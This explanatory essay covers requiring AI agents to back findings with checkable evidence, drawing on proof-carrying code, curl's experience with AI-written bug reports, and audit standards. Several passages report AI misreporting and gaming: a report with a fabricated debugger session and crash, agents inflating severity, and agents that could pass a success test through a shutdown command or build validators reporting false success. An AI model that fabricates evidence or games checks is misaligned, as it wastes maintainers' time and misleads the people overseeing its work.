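# Requiring autonomous agents to attach checkable evidence to every finding

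## What it means for a finding to carry its own proof

An autonomous AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine, with little human direction. People use agents to look for flaws in software, run experiments, prove theorems and summarise documents. Agents make many claims in the course of this work, and they can write a false claim as fluently as a true one. Some organisations therefore accept an agent's claim only if it comes with evidence that someone else, or a program, can check without trusting the agent. Such a claim is called *proof-carrying*, though the proof need not be mathematical.

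Suppose an agent examines an image viewer and claims that the program crashes when it opens a certain file. This claim is a *candidate* because it has not yet passed the required check. The agent attaches the file as *evidence*, since anyone can open it in the viewer and see whether the viewer crashes. A *checker* then tests the evidence. It may be a program, another model or a person, but it must be separate from the agent. Here it is a short program that starts a clean copy of the viewer, opens the file and records whether the viewer crashed. The *gate* is the rule for what may be reported, based on the checker's results. It might require three crashes in three runs of the released version. A candidate that passes the gate becomes a *finding*.

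If the viewer opens the file normally, the gate rejects the candidate, however persuasive the agent's account of the flaw. A false claim can still get through (a *false positive*) if the checker's copy of the viewer is broken and crashes on every file. If the flaw is real but the agent never manages to build a file that triggers it, the result is a *missed finding*. It also helps to record the evidence's *provenance*, meaning what produced it, from which inputs, and on which version. Without that record, someone who opens the file a year later and sees no crash cannot tell whether the report was wrong or the program has since been fixed.

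The Ethereum Foundation's Protocol Security team uses agents to search the Ethereum network's code for bugs. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) explains that the team counts a candidate as a finding only when a self-contained artifact reproduces the failure against the real code and runs for someone who did not write it. One finding was a crash that a remote attacker could trigger in gossipsub, part of the peer-to-peer software that Ethereum's consensus clients use. The developers have since fixed it, and it is public as CVE-2026-34219.

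An explanation cannot replace evidence. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agentic systems, calls for an agent's explanation to point to things others can inspect, such as logs, test results or the exact changes to the code. For agents that repair software, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, use *testimony* to mean the agent's own text, including any test output it has pasted in. Material that a review program has selected and arranged, but not checked, is *structured* evidence. Evidence is *grounded* only when the reviewing side has run its own check.

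Well-organized evidence was a poor substitute for checking. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 structured evidence from 32 records of attempted repairs, it rejected 91% of the defective attempts but also 86% of the acceptable ones. They then supplied the results of each project's official tests, which a reviewer in practice would not have. With those results, GPT-4.1 and one other model correctly judged all 122 attempts in a further set.

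### Proof-carrying code

The phrase comes from *proof-carrying code*, a technique that *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed for a problem in operating systems. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and its code can access data that every other program depends on. Some applications run faster if they can install some of their own code in the kernel. The standard example is a packet filter, a short routine that checks whether the application wants each packet arriving from the network. Inside the kernel, the filter can discard unwanted packets with little overhead, but a faulty or malicious filter could also overwrite the kernel's data.

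The designer of the kernel moves first, by publishing a safety policy. Necula and Lee took theirs from an existing system, the BSD Packet Filter. It has four rules:

- The filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory.
- It may write only to the scratch area.
- All its jumps go forward, so it cannot loop.
- It leaves unchanged certain registers (storage slots in the processor) on which the kernel relies.

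To make the policy checkable, the designer states it in logic. A *precondition* sets out what the kernel guarantees whenever it calls the filter: register r1 holds the address of the packet, r2 holds the packet's length, which is at least 64 bytes, and r3 holds the address of a 16-byte scratch area. If rd(a) means "address a is safe to read", one part of the precondition is

rd(r1 + i) for every i that is a multiple of 8 with 0 ≤ i < r2.

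The designer also supplies a set of proof rules and a procedure that turns any filter into a formula. The procedure starts at the last instruction and works backwards. At each instruction that reads memory it adds the condition that the address is safe to read, and at each one that writes, the condition that the address is safe to write. At a branch it adds the conditions for both paths, each under the assumption that the program took that path. Call the condition it reaches at the first instruction VC₀ and the precondition Pre. The *safety predicate* of the whole filter is then

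for all register values and all states of memory, Pre ⇒ VC₀.

For example, if a filter loads the eight bytes starting at offset 8 of the packet, the procedure requires a proof of rd(r1 + 8). The offset 8 is a multiple of 8, and it is less than r2 because r2 is at least 64, so the precondition gives rd(r1 + 8). Those steps, written in a fixed format, are the proof. A filter that loaded from offset 64 would have no such proof, because the packet might be exactly 64 bytes long, so its author would have to add a length check before the load.

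The untrusted producer, the application's author, builds the proof. Necula and Lee used a simple theorem prover that took about 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it needed no human help. The producer then sends the kernel a single file containing the machine code and the proof.

The kernel's checker ignores anything the producer might say about the code. It extracts the machine code, computes the safety predicate afresh, and tests whether the attached proof is a valid proof of exactly that predicate. The program that tests the proof came to about five pages of C. Necula and Lee measured it on four filters (IP, ARP and TCP are network protocols):

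| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of the whole file | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The kernel checks each filter once, then runs it with no further safety checks. The older BSD system interpreted its filters and tested every memory access while they ran, which made them about ten times slower. After 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the network that Necula and Lee recorded, the TCP filter had saved as much time as it took to check the proof.

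Suppose someone alters the file on its way to the kernel. A change to the code will probably change the safety predicate, so the old proof no longer fits and the checker rejects the file. A change to the proof normally makes it invalid or a proof of something else. If someone alters the code, or both the code and the proof, so that the proof still fits, the new code also satisfies the policy. Necula and Lee therefore describe tampering as "either detected or harmless", where harmless means only that the code follows the four rules. An attacker could replace the filter with one that picks out the wrong packets, and the checker would pass it, because the policy covers memory and termination but not which packets to accept.

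### What carries over to agents

*Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula and Lee, 1998) applies proof-carrying code to "agents," a term that then meant programs that move from one computer to another. The scheme suits AI agents for much the same reasons.

The receiver sets the standard that evidence must meet, because an agent free to choose its own standard could always find one that its evidence met. In the packet-filter case, the producer has no say in what counts as safe. Necula and Lee considered letting a producer propose its own policy, but the receiver would first have had to establish that the proposal implied some basic notion of safety. In the image-viewer example, the maintainers decide that a crash of the released version counts and that a warning message does not.

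The receiver also does not need to trust the producer. The usual alternative to a proof in 1996 was a digital signature, which shows who sent a program but not whether the program is safe. Necula adds in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that even trusted people, and the compilers they write, make errors or act maliciously. With a proof, it does not matter whether a careful engineer, a crude theorem prover or an attacker wrote it. The same holds for the crash file, which crashes the viewer whether the agent reached it by sound reasoning or by luck.

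The receiver doesn't have to trust the sender, but Necula writes that it must still trust the checking program and the soundness of its own policy. The checker can be wrong, as a recent case in Linux shows. Users load small programs into the Linux kernel through eBPF, the successor to the packet filter, and two research projects have added proof-carrying code to eBPF so that the kernel can accept safe programs its own analysis wrongly rejects. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) examined the checker from one of these projects, about five thousand lines of C, and found 13 bugs. For some proof steps, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the user had supplied. Cai and colleagues showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs into the kernel. They then wrote a replacement and proved it correct, but the receiver must still trust the C compiler and the part of the kernel that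 builds the formula.

The third thing that carries over is that evidence takes much less work to check than to produce. Necula and Lee's prover needed at least 5 seconds and their checker at most 2.35 milliseconds, a ratio of more than two thousand. A prover has to search through many applicable rules, most of which lead nowhere, while a checker only confirms each step of a proof it is given. In the logic that Necula and Lee used, no program can settle every formula, but checking a given proof always finishes. An agent may likewise spend hours on the viewer's source code before it finds a file that crashes the viewer, and the checker then needs only seconds to open that file. This difference lets a receiver keep up with a producer that works much faster than people do.

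Checking evidence is often easier than producing it, but this isn't guaranteed. Necula says only that checking is "believed to be much easier" than generating proofs. Proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program, and when Necula and Lee tried a routine with a loop, they had to write part of the supporting logic by hand. With agents, how much easier checking is depends heavily on the claim. An agent can prove that a viewer crashes by supplying one file that crashes it. If the agent claims that the viewer never crashes, no file can prove it, and a checker may have to repeat the whole search.

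### What does not carry over

A safety proof covers every packet the filter could receive, while a crash file covers one input, on one version, in one environment. That is enough to show that a crash occurs, but it reveals little about the cause or whether an attacker could exploit it. Even Necula and Lee's theorem strictly applies to a simplified model of the processor, without its cache or timing. That model was accurate enough for packet filters. But agents mostly report on running systems, written sources or experiments, and usually nobody has a model of these precise enough to prove things about.

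Koomullil (2026) explains in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* that a program can verify that a stated calculation follows from its inputs, for instance that the weighted coverage of a set of claims is exactly 82.3%. To verify that a diagnosis is correct, the program would need a formal description of the world, which Koomullil does not attempt. The scheme's guarantees hold only if certain named assumptions hold, including that a language model has correctly judged whether a passage supports a claim. Naming this assumption lets a receiver reject it, but the assumption may still be false.

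Some questions give a program little to check. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), a paper on program analysis with language models, gives the example of an analyst who wants to know whether a recently disclosed vulnerability affects the version in use. A checker for such a question may be too hard to build, or the evidence may be hard to state formally. Other claims can have good evidence that still does not fully establish them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers the claim that a log contains every external action an agent took. An auditor can compare the log, in both directions, with an independent record that every relevant action must reach, but this cannot show that no action bypassed both.

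Grounded evidence is also hard to get when nobody has prepared the check in advance. Requiring it worked for Guo and colleagues when they had decisive official tests, but they then tried to do without them. They had a separate program write tests, kept only those that failed on the code before the agent's repair, and added automatic checks for errors that the repair had introduced. On 121 repair attempts, this method caught 76% of the defective ones but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. Most of the wrong rejections came after the automatic checks had run out and the case had passed to a reviewing model.

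The safety policy has no ready-made equivalent either. Necula and Lee could borrow four rules that kernel designers already accepted. No comparable list defines when a software flaw is serious, when a source supports a sentence or when an experiment confirms a hypothesis, so each project has to write its own rules, and the checker won't catch a mistake in them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports on a project in which AI agents, mostly the model Claude Opus 5.5, built checkers for the answers of automated solvers. In every failure that the project's gates caught, the agents' own checks had passed. One validator reported full success although its definitions allowed a spurious proof. The paper concludes that the specifications matter most and that no tool can check them. A program can stop an agent from altering a specification, but someone still has to read it and judge whether it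 sets the right requirements.

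## Why reports without evidence became unworkable

An agent can write a convincing report without evidence in minutes, and a person may need hours to establish that it is wrong. Evidence, by contrast, is usually easier to check than to produce. Open-source software projects ran into this problem with bare reports early because they invite strangers to report security flaws. Some also run a *bug bounty*, which pays for genuine reports.

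The curl project has documented the problem in unusual detail. It makes a program and a library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and still works on it full time. In *OSS in spite of AI*, a talk at the FOSDEM conference in early 2026, he explained that reporters once had to spend hours digging out the details of a flaw, and the project spent time assessing the report in return. This "built-in friction" kept the number of reports down. Now anyone can ask a chatbot for a security problem, tell it to make the problem sound terrible, and send the answer without checking it.

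Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for a talk in October, include an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time for each, reviewing them cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to generate and $36 to review. The 30-minute figure looks more like an assumption than a measurement, but curl's team has often needed longer.

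### What a false report costs

The curl project started its bug bounty in 2019. After six years, Stenberg counted 520 reports. The team had confirmed 78 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities, and another 104 described bugs that did not affect security. The remaining 338 (65%) were invalid, but he had marked only 11 of those as "AI slop", or worthless machine-written text.

The share of reports that were confirmed then fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% from 2025, while the number of reports doubled, according to figures from Stenberg in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each. Each report therefore took 1.5 to 12 person-hours.

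Suppose that checking a report takes h hours on average and that a share p of the reports is real. The team has to check 1/p reports, on average, to find one real flaw, so each real flaw costs h/p hours. At 2 hours per report, that is 13 hours when 15% are real and 40 hours when 5% are. The same calculation for the two ends of curl's range gives:

| Hours to check one report | Hours per real flaw at 15% | Hours per real flaw at 5% |
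|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (three people, half an hour each) | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 13 | 40 |
| 12 (four people, three hours each) | 80 | 240 |

Stenberg could lose three hours to a bad report and still have time for other work, but some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl.

Discarding the obviously AI-written reports would not have helped much. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were slop and about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Without the slop, only about 6% of the remaining reports would have been genuine. He also complained of "human slop", reports that were just as poor but that the team could not immediately identify as AI-written, though it often suspected they were.

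### The invented crash

In May 2025 curl received a report of a critical flaw, titled "HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit". HTTP/3 is a recent version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. The report, which Stenberg went through in the FOSDEM talk, ran to hundreds of lines and looked careful. It included the version of curl tested, a small patch to apply to an existing HTTP/3 server, and exploit code to run against curl.

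The report then showed the supposed result, a session in gdb, a debugger for stopping a running program and inspecting its memory. In the session, curl crashed with a segmentation fault, the error that occurs when a program touches memory it may not use. One of the processor's registers held the value 41 repeated, the code for the letter A. Security researchers often fill test input with that letter, so finding it in a register suggests that an attacker's data has overwritten something important.

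Stenberg explained in his October slides that the function in which curl supposedly crashed does not exist, the crash does not occur, and the debugger session and register contents are made up. He said that the report would look credible to anyone who had never seen curl's code, and that the person who sent it certainly had no idea whether it was true.

The debugger session looked like evidence, but it was only testimony in Guo and colleagues' sense. The exploit code was different in principle because curl's team could run it. But someone first had to patch and set up a server, and nothing in the report suggested that its sender had ever done so. A useful reproducer, meaning a program or input that makes the failure happen again, has to run with little preparation.

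Asking the reporter for clarification did not help either. Stenberg told Computer Weekly that reporters who did not understand his questions passed them to the AI and pasted back its long answers. Bad reports had once been easy to spot, but a large, detailed one could now seem valid for some time before the inconsistencies showed.

### From worthless reports to too many good ones

In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, some described real bugs and took a long time to handle, but none was a vulnerability. The project had already counted twenty reports that year. Ten days later, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty would end on 31 January. He hoped that removing the money would stop people from sending poor reports. The drawback was that bounties also attract skilled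 researchers who make their living from them.

The project also stopped taking reports through HackerOne and began taking them through GitHub, which hosts its code. Fewer reports arrived, but Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* noted that AI slop had already reached the new inbox. In March curl went back to HackerOne because GitHub had not worked well enough, but it did not bring back the payments.

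Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April slop was no longer a problem. The team was again confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, and a larger share than before described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use, and they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

The timing does not show whether ending the bounty improved the reports, because within about two months curl also changed platforms twice and AI tools improved. Stenberg mainly credited the tools. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, quotes him as saying that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" to explain the change, and that countless other projects, many of them not on HackerOne, had seen it too. In his informal poll on the social network Mastodon, people from more than two dozen projects, including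 Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend.

In the two-hour example, the recovery brought the time spent per real flaw back to about 13 hours. But the total workload is the number of reports times the hours each one takes, and both had grown. In mid-2025 curl averaged about two reports a week. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by late May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. According to his October slides, better reports take longer to assess, from hours to days for each issue. A team that gets seven reports a week and spends eight hours on each needs 56 hours a week for reports alone, more than the 50 Stenberg typically works.

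A real flaw also creates work that a false report doesn't. Someone has to write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory and keep in touch with the researcher. In May, halfway through the release cycle, the team had a project record of twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on the reports, and he was worried about his teammates.

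HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told Computer Weekly that curl's experience "looks meaningfully different" from that of many other programs. He said open-source projects often have small teams and little protection from incoming reports, while most HackerOne customers have someone else triage the reports first, sorting them into real, false, duplicate and unimportant. HackerOne sells that service, so it has an interest in this account. But the difference he describes is in staffing, and a company that pays for triage still pays for the hours it takes.

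### Demands for proof and for patches

In May 2026, GitHub tightened the rules of the bug bounty for its own platform after a sharp increase in reports that lacked a proof of concept or described theoretical attacks that did not hold up. Under the rules in GitHub's *Raising the bar*, a complete report needs a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker could achieve. A report that only says a flaw "could lead to" some harm is incomplete. GitHub welcomes AI tools but expects researchers to validate the output before submitting it, as they should with any other scanner.

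A small change to the formula shows how much time such a rule could save. Let R be the hours a real report takes and F the hours a false one takes. For each real report there are (1 − p)/p false ones, so each real flaw costs

R + F(1 − p)/p hours.

At p = 5% there are 19 false reports for each real one. If every report takes 2 hours, the total is 40 hours, as before. If each false report comes with a reproducer that fails within five minutes, the 19 false ones take about an hour and a half, and the total falls to about 3.6 hours. This best case assumes that the reproducer is easy to run and that its failure is enough to reject the report. The time spent on real reports stays the same, so the rule saves much less once most reports describe something real.

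*Next chapter* (2026), published in July, reports that GitHub's queue was still growing despite the earlier changes. It gives no figures, so the proof-of-concept rule may still have slowed the growth. GitHub responded by restricting who could submit as well as what they submitted. Researchers whose HackerOne record falls below a threshold get up to four initial submissions to establish themselves. GitHub also set its public payments at $250 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, and created an invitation-only program that pays $1,000 and at least $30,000 respectively.

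Stenberg had pointed out a year earlier that a newcomer with a bad record can get around a reputation system by opening another account. GitHub's limit slows such a person down but cannot stop someone who keeps returning under new names. The opposite mistake, failing to recognize credible reporters, also does harm. Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, complained that programs now take far longer to review legitimate reports. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, he says he cannot see himself continuing to report to certain programs that fail to distinguish him from someone with no credibility.

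At the Linux kernel project, the main complaint was duplicate reports. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that AI reports had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*, which contains his announcement, describes people spending all their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed weeks earlier. A reproducer doesn't prevent duplicates, because every report of the same flaw can include a valid one.

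The first of Torvalds's two conclusions was that a bug found with AI is hardly a secret, so handling it on a private list wastes everyone's time. New kernel documentation explains how to report such bugs. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, has made a similar argument against embargoes, in which a project keeps a flaw quiet while it prepares a fix. He wrote that if a widely available tool found the flaw, someone else may publish it the next day.

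Torvalds also asked people who use AI tools to read the documentation, write a patch and add something of their own to what the AI produced. Stenberg's October slides suggest that including a patch would save less time than one might expect. Reports to curl rarely contain fixes, but the team can usually fix a flaw quickly once it has confirmed it. Most of the time goes into understanding the report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability. A patch may still help by showing that the sender understood the code, though AI tools can now write patches too.

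### Real flaws that may not matter

In the October talk, Stenberg describes the reports curl now receives as "technically correct" but "often wrong about security". In his view, AI is very good at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context. A bug is any behavior the developers did not intend, and it is a vulnerability only if it lets an attacker do something the software should prevent. In one April week, curl received seven reports, and the team confirmed one as a vulnerability. As Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, reports kept describing what the team considered "just bugs", and several recent ones had turned out to be cases of unclear documentation.

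Even a reproducer that works every time can leave open whether a finding is a vulnerability. GitHub gives the example of a Git hook, a script that Git, the version-control program, runs automatically at certain points. A researcher could show that a malicious project's hook runs code on the computer of anyone who checks out the project. GitHub would still not count this as a vulnerability, because Git works that way by design and the user chose to trust the project. The evidence proves that the code runs, but whether this breaches a security boundary depends on where GitHub has drawn the boundary, and someone might reasonably argue for drawing it elsewhere.

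Even confirmed vulnerabilities vary in importance. In May, Stenberg wrote that all the vulnerabilities found in curl over the last few years had been low or medium severity, and that the project had last published a high-severity one in October 2023. The first scan of curl with Anthropic's model Mythos found a single vulnerability, which was low severity.

The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. The maintainers rested and returned to features and code they had neglected. Stenberg judged the break a success, though he could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited. Reports resumed in August. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced that the release due on 14 October would fix one high-severity flaw and 21 lesser ones. The team had moved the release forward by a few weeks because of the report about the high-severity flaw, and it could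 learn how important that report was only by assessing it.

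## Stating a claim and deciding what would prove it

Whether evidence is good enough depends on the claim it is supposed to prove, as GitHub's Git hook example illustrates. The claim therefore has to be precise before anyone can judge the evidence. If a finding is only that something "looks risky", nobody can tell what evidence would prove it or what result would disprove it.

### From a suspicion to a candidate

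The Ethereum Foundation's security team describes each candidate in a fixed form with six fields. Baxevanis gives the form as an empty template, so the example below is invented.

Suppose a program exchanges messages with other computers on a network, its *peers*, some of which belong to strangers. Its decoder turns the bytes of each incoming message into data the program can use. An agent reads the code and reports, "This decoder looks risky." What the agent has noticed is that each message begins with a count of the entries that follow, and that the decoder never compares this count with the length of the message. As a candidate, the suspicion might look like this:

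| Field | What the team asks for | The decoder example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A component and an entry point that an attacker can actually reach | The entry-list decoder in the current release, reached by a message from any peer |
| Invariant | The property that must hold | No message from a peer can stop the program |
| Mechanism | The specific way the property might break | A count that is too high makes the decoder read past the end of the message |
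| Success | Observable proof | The program exits within five seconds of receiving the message |
| Reproducer | A self-contained artifact that runs against the real code | A script that starts the released program, connects as a peer and sends a message with a count of 10 but only 9 entries |
| Dedup | A key that stops two agents from chasing the same thing | Entry-list decoder, count not checked against length |

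A test can disprove this claim. If the program rejects the message and keeps running, the agent was wrong about this mechanism, even if it still considers the decoder risky.

Baxevanis's team repeatedly sees reproducers that build an internal value by hand that no real input could produce. The target field guards against this mistake. The invariant is needed because some programs stop on purpose, for instance when their own settings file is damaged. The dedup key describes the fault but not the exact input, since a second agent might trigger the same fault with a different input, such as a count of 500. A key as broad as "decoder crash" would merge separate faults, and the team might lose one of them.

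In the Ethereum team's system, some agents write hypotheses and specify the proof that would settle each one, and others try to build the reproducers, so the test for success is set before anyone knows what the reproducer will do. Agents can still game the test. If it only requires the program to exit, a script could pass by sending an ordinary shutdown command. One remedy is to add a control in which the same script, with the count corrected to 9, must leave the program running.

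### One report, several claims

A full report on the decoder would make at least four claims: the fault exists, an attacker can reach it, it is serious, and nobody has reported it before. Strong evidence for one of these claims may not support another at all.

Suppose the program has a filter that discards any message whose length does not match its count. A test that calls the decoder directly will still crash it, so the fault exists, but no peer can trigger it. The script in the example avoids this problem by sending its message over the network, as an attacker would. But it proves only that the fault is reachable with the settings the script uses. If the script first has to turn on a rarely used option, most users may be safe. Baxevanis's team therefore checks separately whether a real attacker could reach each fault in a normal configuration.

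To judge severity, the team compares the resources an attack requires with the damage it does to the network. A fault that any single peer can trigger is much worse than one that requires special access or enormous resources. The decoder script shows that one message stops one copy of the program, but not how many computers run that version or whether the program restarts by itself within seconds. Someone has to measure both. The agent's own severity rating is a poor substitute because, as Baxevanis notes, agents inflate severity to match their dramatic write-ups.

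The team checks whether each candidate is new by comparing it with a running list of what it already knows, has fixed or has rejected. A candidate that matches nothing on the list is new to the team, but someone else may have already reported the fault privately to the developers.

Reviewers who judge a fault and its severity as separate claims can accept that the fault exists and reject the stated severity. If they have to accept or reject the whole report, they will either discard a real fault or pass on an exaggerated severity.

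### How auditors judge evidence

Financial auditors have a similar problem because they examine accounts that a company has prepared about itself. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board publishes the international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish regulator's edition, requires auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence and appropriateness to its quality, which depends on its relevance to the conclusion and its reliability.

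Whether evidence is relevant depends on the claim. An auditor who has counted the goods in a warehouse has evidence that they exist, but still needs evidence of what they are worth. Relevance can also depend on where a test starts. To find out whether a company has overstated its debts, an auditor can go through the debts it has recorded. That won't reveal debts the company left out. To find those, the auditor has to start from something else, such as unpaid invoices or suppliers' statements. Similarly, rechecking an agent's findings can reveal false positives but not missed findings.

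Auditors need more evidence when the risk of error is high and may need less when the evidence is strong, but IAASA warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Running the script once could settle whether the fault exists, while ten more pages of an agent's reasoning about the decoder would add little. A claim that the message stops the program *every* time would need many runs.

The standard gives rules of thumb for reliability. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained by asking someone, and originals are more reliable than copies. By these rules, a test that the checker runs is better evidence than test output that an agent has pasted into its report. The rules have exceptions, and an outside source may be unreliable because it knows too little.

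Evidence is also more reliable when it is independent of whoever makes the claim. Auditors usually gain more assurance when evidence from different sources agrees, especially if one source is outside the company. When they use information the company produced, they must assess whether it is accurate, complete and detailed enough for their purpose. A log written by the agent needs the same assessment. A reproducer written by the agent is less of a problem if someone else reads it and runs it on a clean copy of the program, because the result then comes from the program.

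The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which publishes standards for audits of government programs, is the better guide to repeatability. In GAO's *Requirements*, reliability includes the consistency of results when someone measures or tests the information. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* also tells auditors to document their work in enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what they did and how they reached their conclusions. The Ethereum team goes further and requires its reproducers to run for someone who did not write them. But a repeatable result can still be wrong, because a faulty checker may give the same wrong answer every time.

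Neither standard sets a numerical threshold. Under GAO's rules, the evidence has to be enough to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable, and whether it is enough is a matter of professional judgment. An automatic gate can't apply professional judgment to each case, so someone has to set a rule beforehand, such as requiring three crashes in three runs.

The international standard is now under revision. IAASB (2026) has proposed redefining audit evidence to reflect the digital environment and strengthening the requirements for judging its relevance and reliability. The proposals are open for comment until 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027.

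### The elements of a finding

GAO also divides a finding into four elements. The *criteria* are the required or desired state, and the *condition* is the situation that exists. The *cause* is the reason for the difference between them, and the *effect* is the consequence of that difference. Performance audits examine how well a program works, and GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) applies to those that began on or after 15 December 2025.

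In the decoder example, the criteria are that no message from a peer can stop the program, and the condition is that one does. The cause is the missing comparison between count and length. The effect is the disruption to users or the network.

The cause needs its own evidence, because the program might have crashed for another reason, such as a lack of memory. A good test is to add the missing comparison, change nothing else and run the script again. If the program no longer crashes, the explanation is probably right. The Ethereum form has a field for the suspected mechanism but none for the effect, which the team assesses later when it compares the costs to the attacker and the network.

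Not every finding needs all four elements. GAO requires only those needed to meet the audit's objectives, so an audit meant only to establish a program's current state can report the condition alone. Likewise, a report that a message stops the program can be complete without an explanation, provided the agent does not claim to have one.

### Four types of claim in Pramana

The audit standards leave it to people to match evidence to claims. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a format in which an agent has to label each important claim by type, and the type determines the check. The name is a term from classical Indian philosophy for a means of valid knowledge. There are four types:

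- A *measurement* claim reports a value from a direct observation or a structured record. The checker fetches the record again and compares the values.
- An *inference* claim draws a conclusion from stated premises by a named method. The checker repeats the inference.
- An *analogy* claim rests on similarity to a known case. The checker recalculates the similarity.
- A *citation* claim attributes something to an authoritative source. The checker fetches the source and looks for the quoted passage.

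Each check marks a claim as verified, rejected or unverifiable. The third label exists so that a claim nobody could check isn't counted as false.

In Kadaboina's worked example, an agent prices an insurance policy. The agent makes a measurement claim about the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, credit score and past insurance claims, and the checker compares the figures with the applicant's record. The agent then makes an inference claim that the applicant qualifies for "tier 2" pricing because the debt ratio is below 0.40, the credit score is at least 700 and the applicant has made no insurance claims for three years. The checker applies the named pricing rule to those premises. Finally, the agent makes a citation claim that quotes the company's policy document. The checker looks for the quotation and compares a digital fingerprint of the document with one the agent recorded earlier, to detect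 any change to the text.

All three claims can pass even if the price is unfair. The checks establish that the agent copied the figures correctly, applied the rule it named and quoted the policy accurately. Kadaboina leaves the regulator to decide whether the rule is rational and statistically justified. The format also doesn't stop someone from inventing a source at an address they control, though the record would show which source the agent used.

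Two of the checks can be weaker than they look. If a language model repeats the inference, it may give a different answer next time, and the record then only lets an auditor compare the answers. If an analogy claim omits its similarity score, the checker marks it as verified as long as the calculation produces a score, however low. Kadaboina recommends that regulated users require these claims to include one.

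The paper's experiment is a small pilot that tested the main alternative to Pramana, in which language models judge another model's output. It did not test Pramana itself. Kadaboina took 100 short programming problems from two public collections, HumanEval and MBPP, and made a faulty version of each reference solution with small automatic changes, such as swapping an operator. Groups of three model calls then judged the original and faulty versions.

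By majority vote, three different Anthropic models flagged 98% of the faulty versions but also 27% of the originals. The apparent false alarm rate was 5% on HumanEval and 42% on MBPP. Kadaboina examined the disputed cases and concluded that some of the MBPP originals had real defects that their tests missed. In those cases the reviewers were right that the code had a defect, but the experiment counted a false alarm because the code passed its tests. The measured error rate therefore depended partly on which claim the experiment scored.

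The difference between the collections may have other causes. Kadaboina had chosen the reviewers' instructions using some of the same problems, and was the only person to judge the disputed cases. The number of opinions can also mislead. In the pilot, three calls to the same model, set to minimum randomness, returned identical verdicts, so the three votes carried no more information than one.

The table below covers Pramana's types along with the claims that usually appear in a report of a software fault.

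| Claim | Suitable evidence | What the evidence leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A fault exists | A reproducer, run on the released version | That an attacker can reach the fault |
| An attacker can reach it | A reproducer that uses only the attacker's access and normal settings | That the damage would be serious |
| It is serious | Measurements of the attacker's cost, the damage and the number of systems affected | That anyone will exploit it |
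| It has a particular cause | The same test before and after a change to that cause alone | That no other fault contributes |
| It is new | A search of known, fixed and rejected issues | That nobody has reported it elsewhere |
| A record contains a value (measurement) | A fresh copy of the record | That the record is accurate |
| A conclusion follows (inference) | A repeat of the named method on the stated premises | That the premises are true and the method is sound |
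| Two cases are alike (analogy) | A recalculated similarity score, compared with a set minimum | That the cases are alike in the ways that matter |
| A source contains a statement (citation) | The source itself, with the passage located | That the statement is true |
| A search found nothing | A record of what the search covered and its success rate on known faults | That no fault exists |

### When the claim is that nothing is there

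Baxevanis counts "We looked hard and found nothing" as a real result. When the Ethereum team runs its agents on mature, heavily audited code, almost no candidates survive. But an agent that barely looked can report the same thing. Auditors may find an error in the accounts by asking people questions, but under their rules the answers alone are ordinarily not enough to show that there is no material error. An agent's assurance that it checked everything should carry no more weight than those answers.

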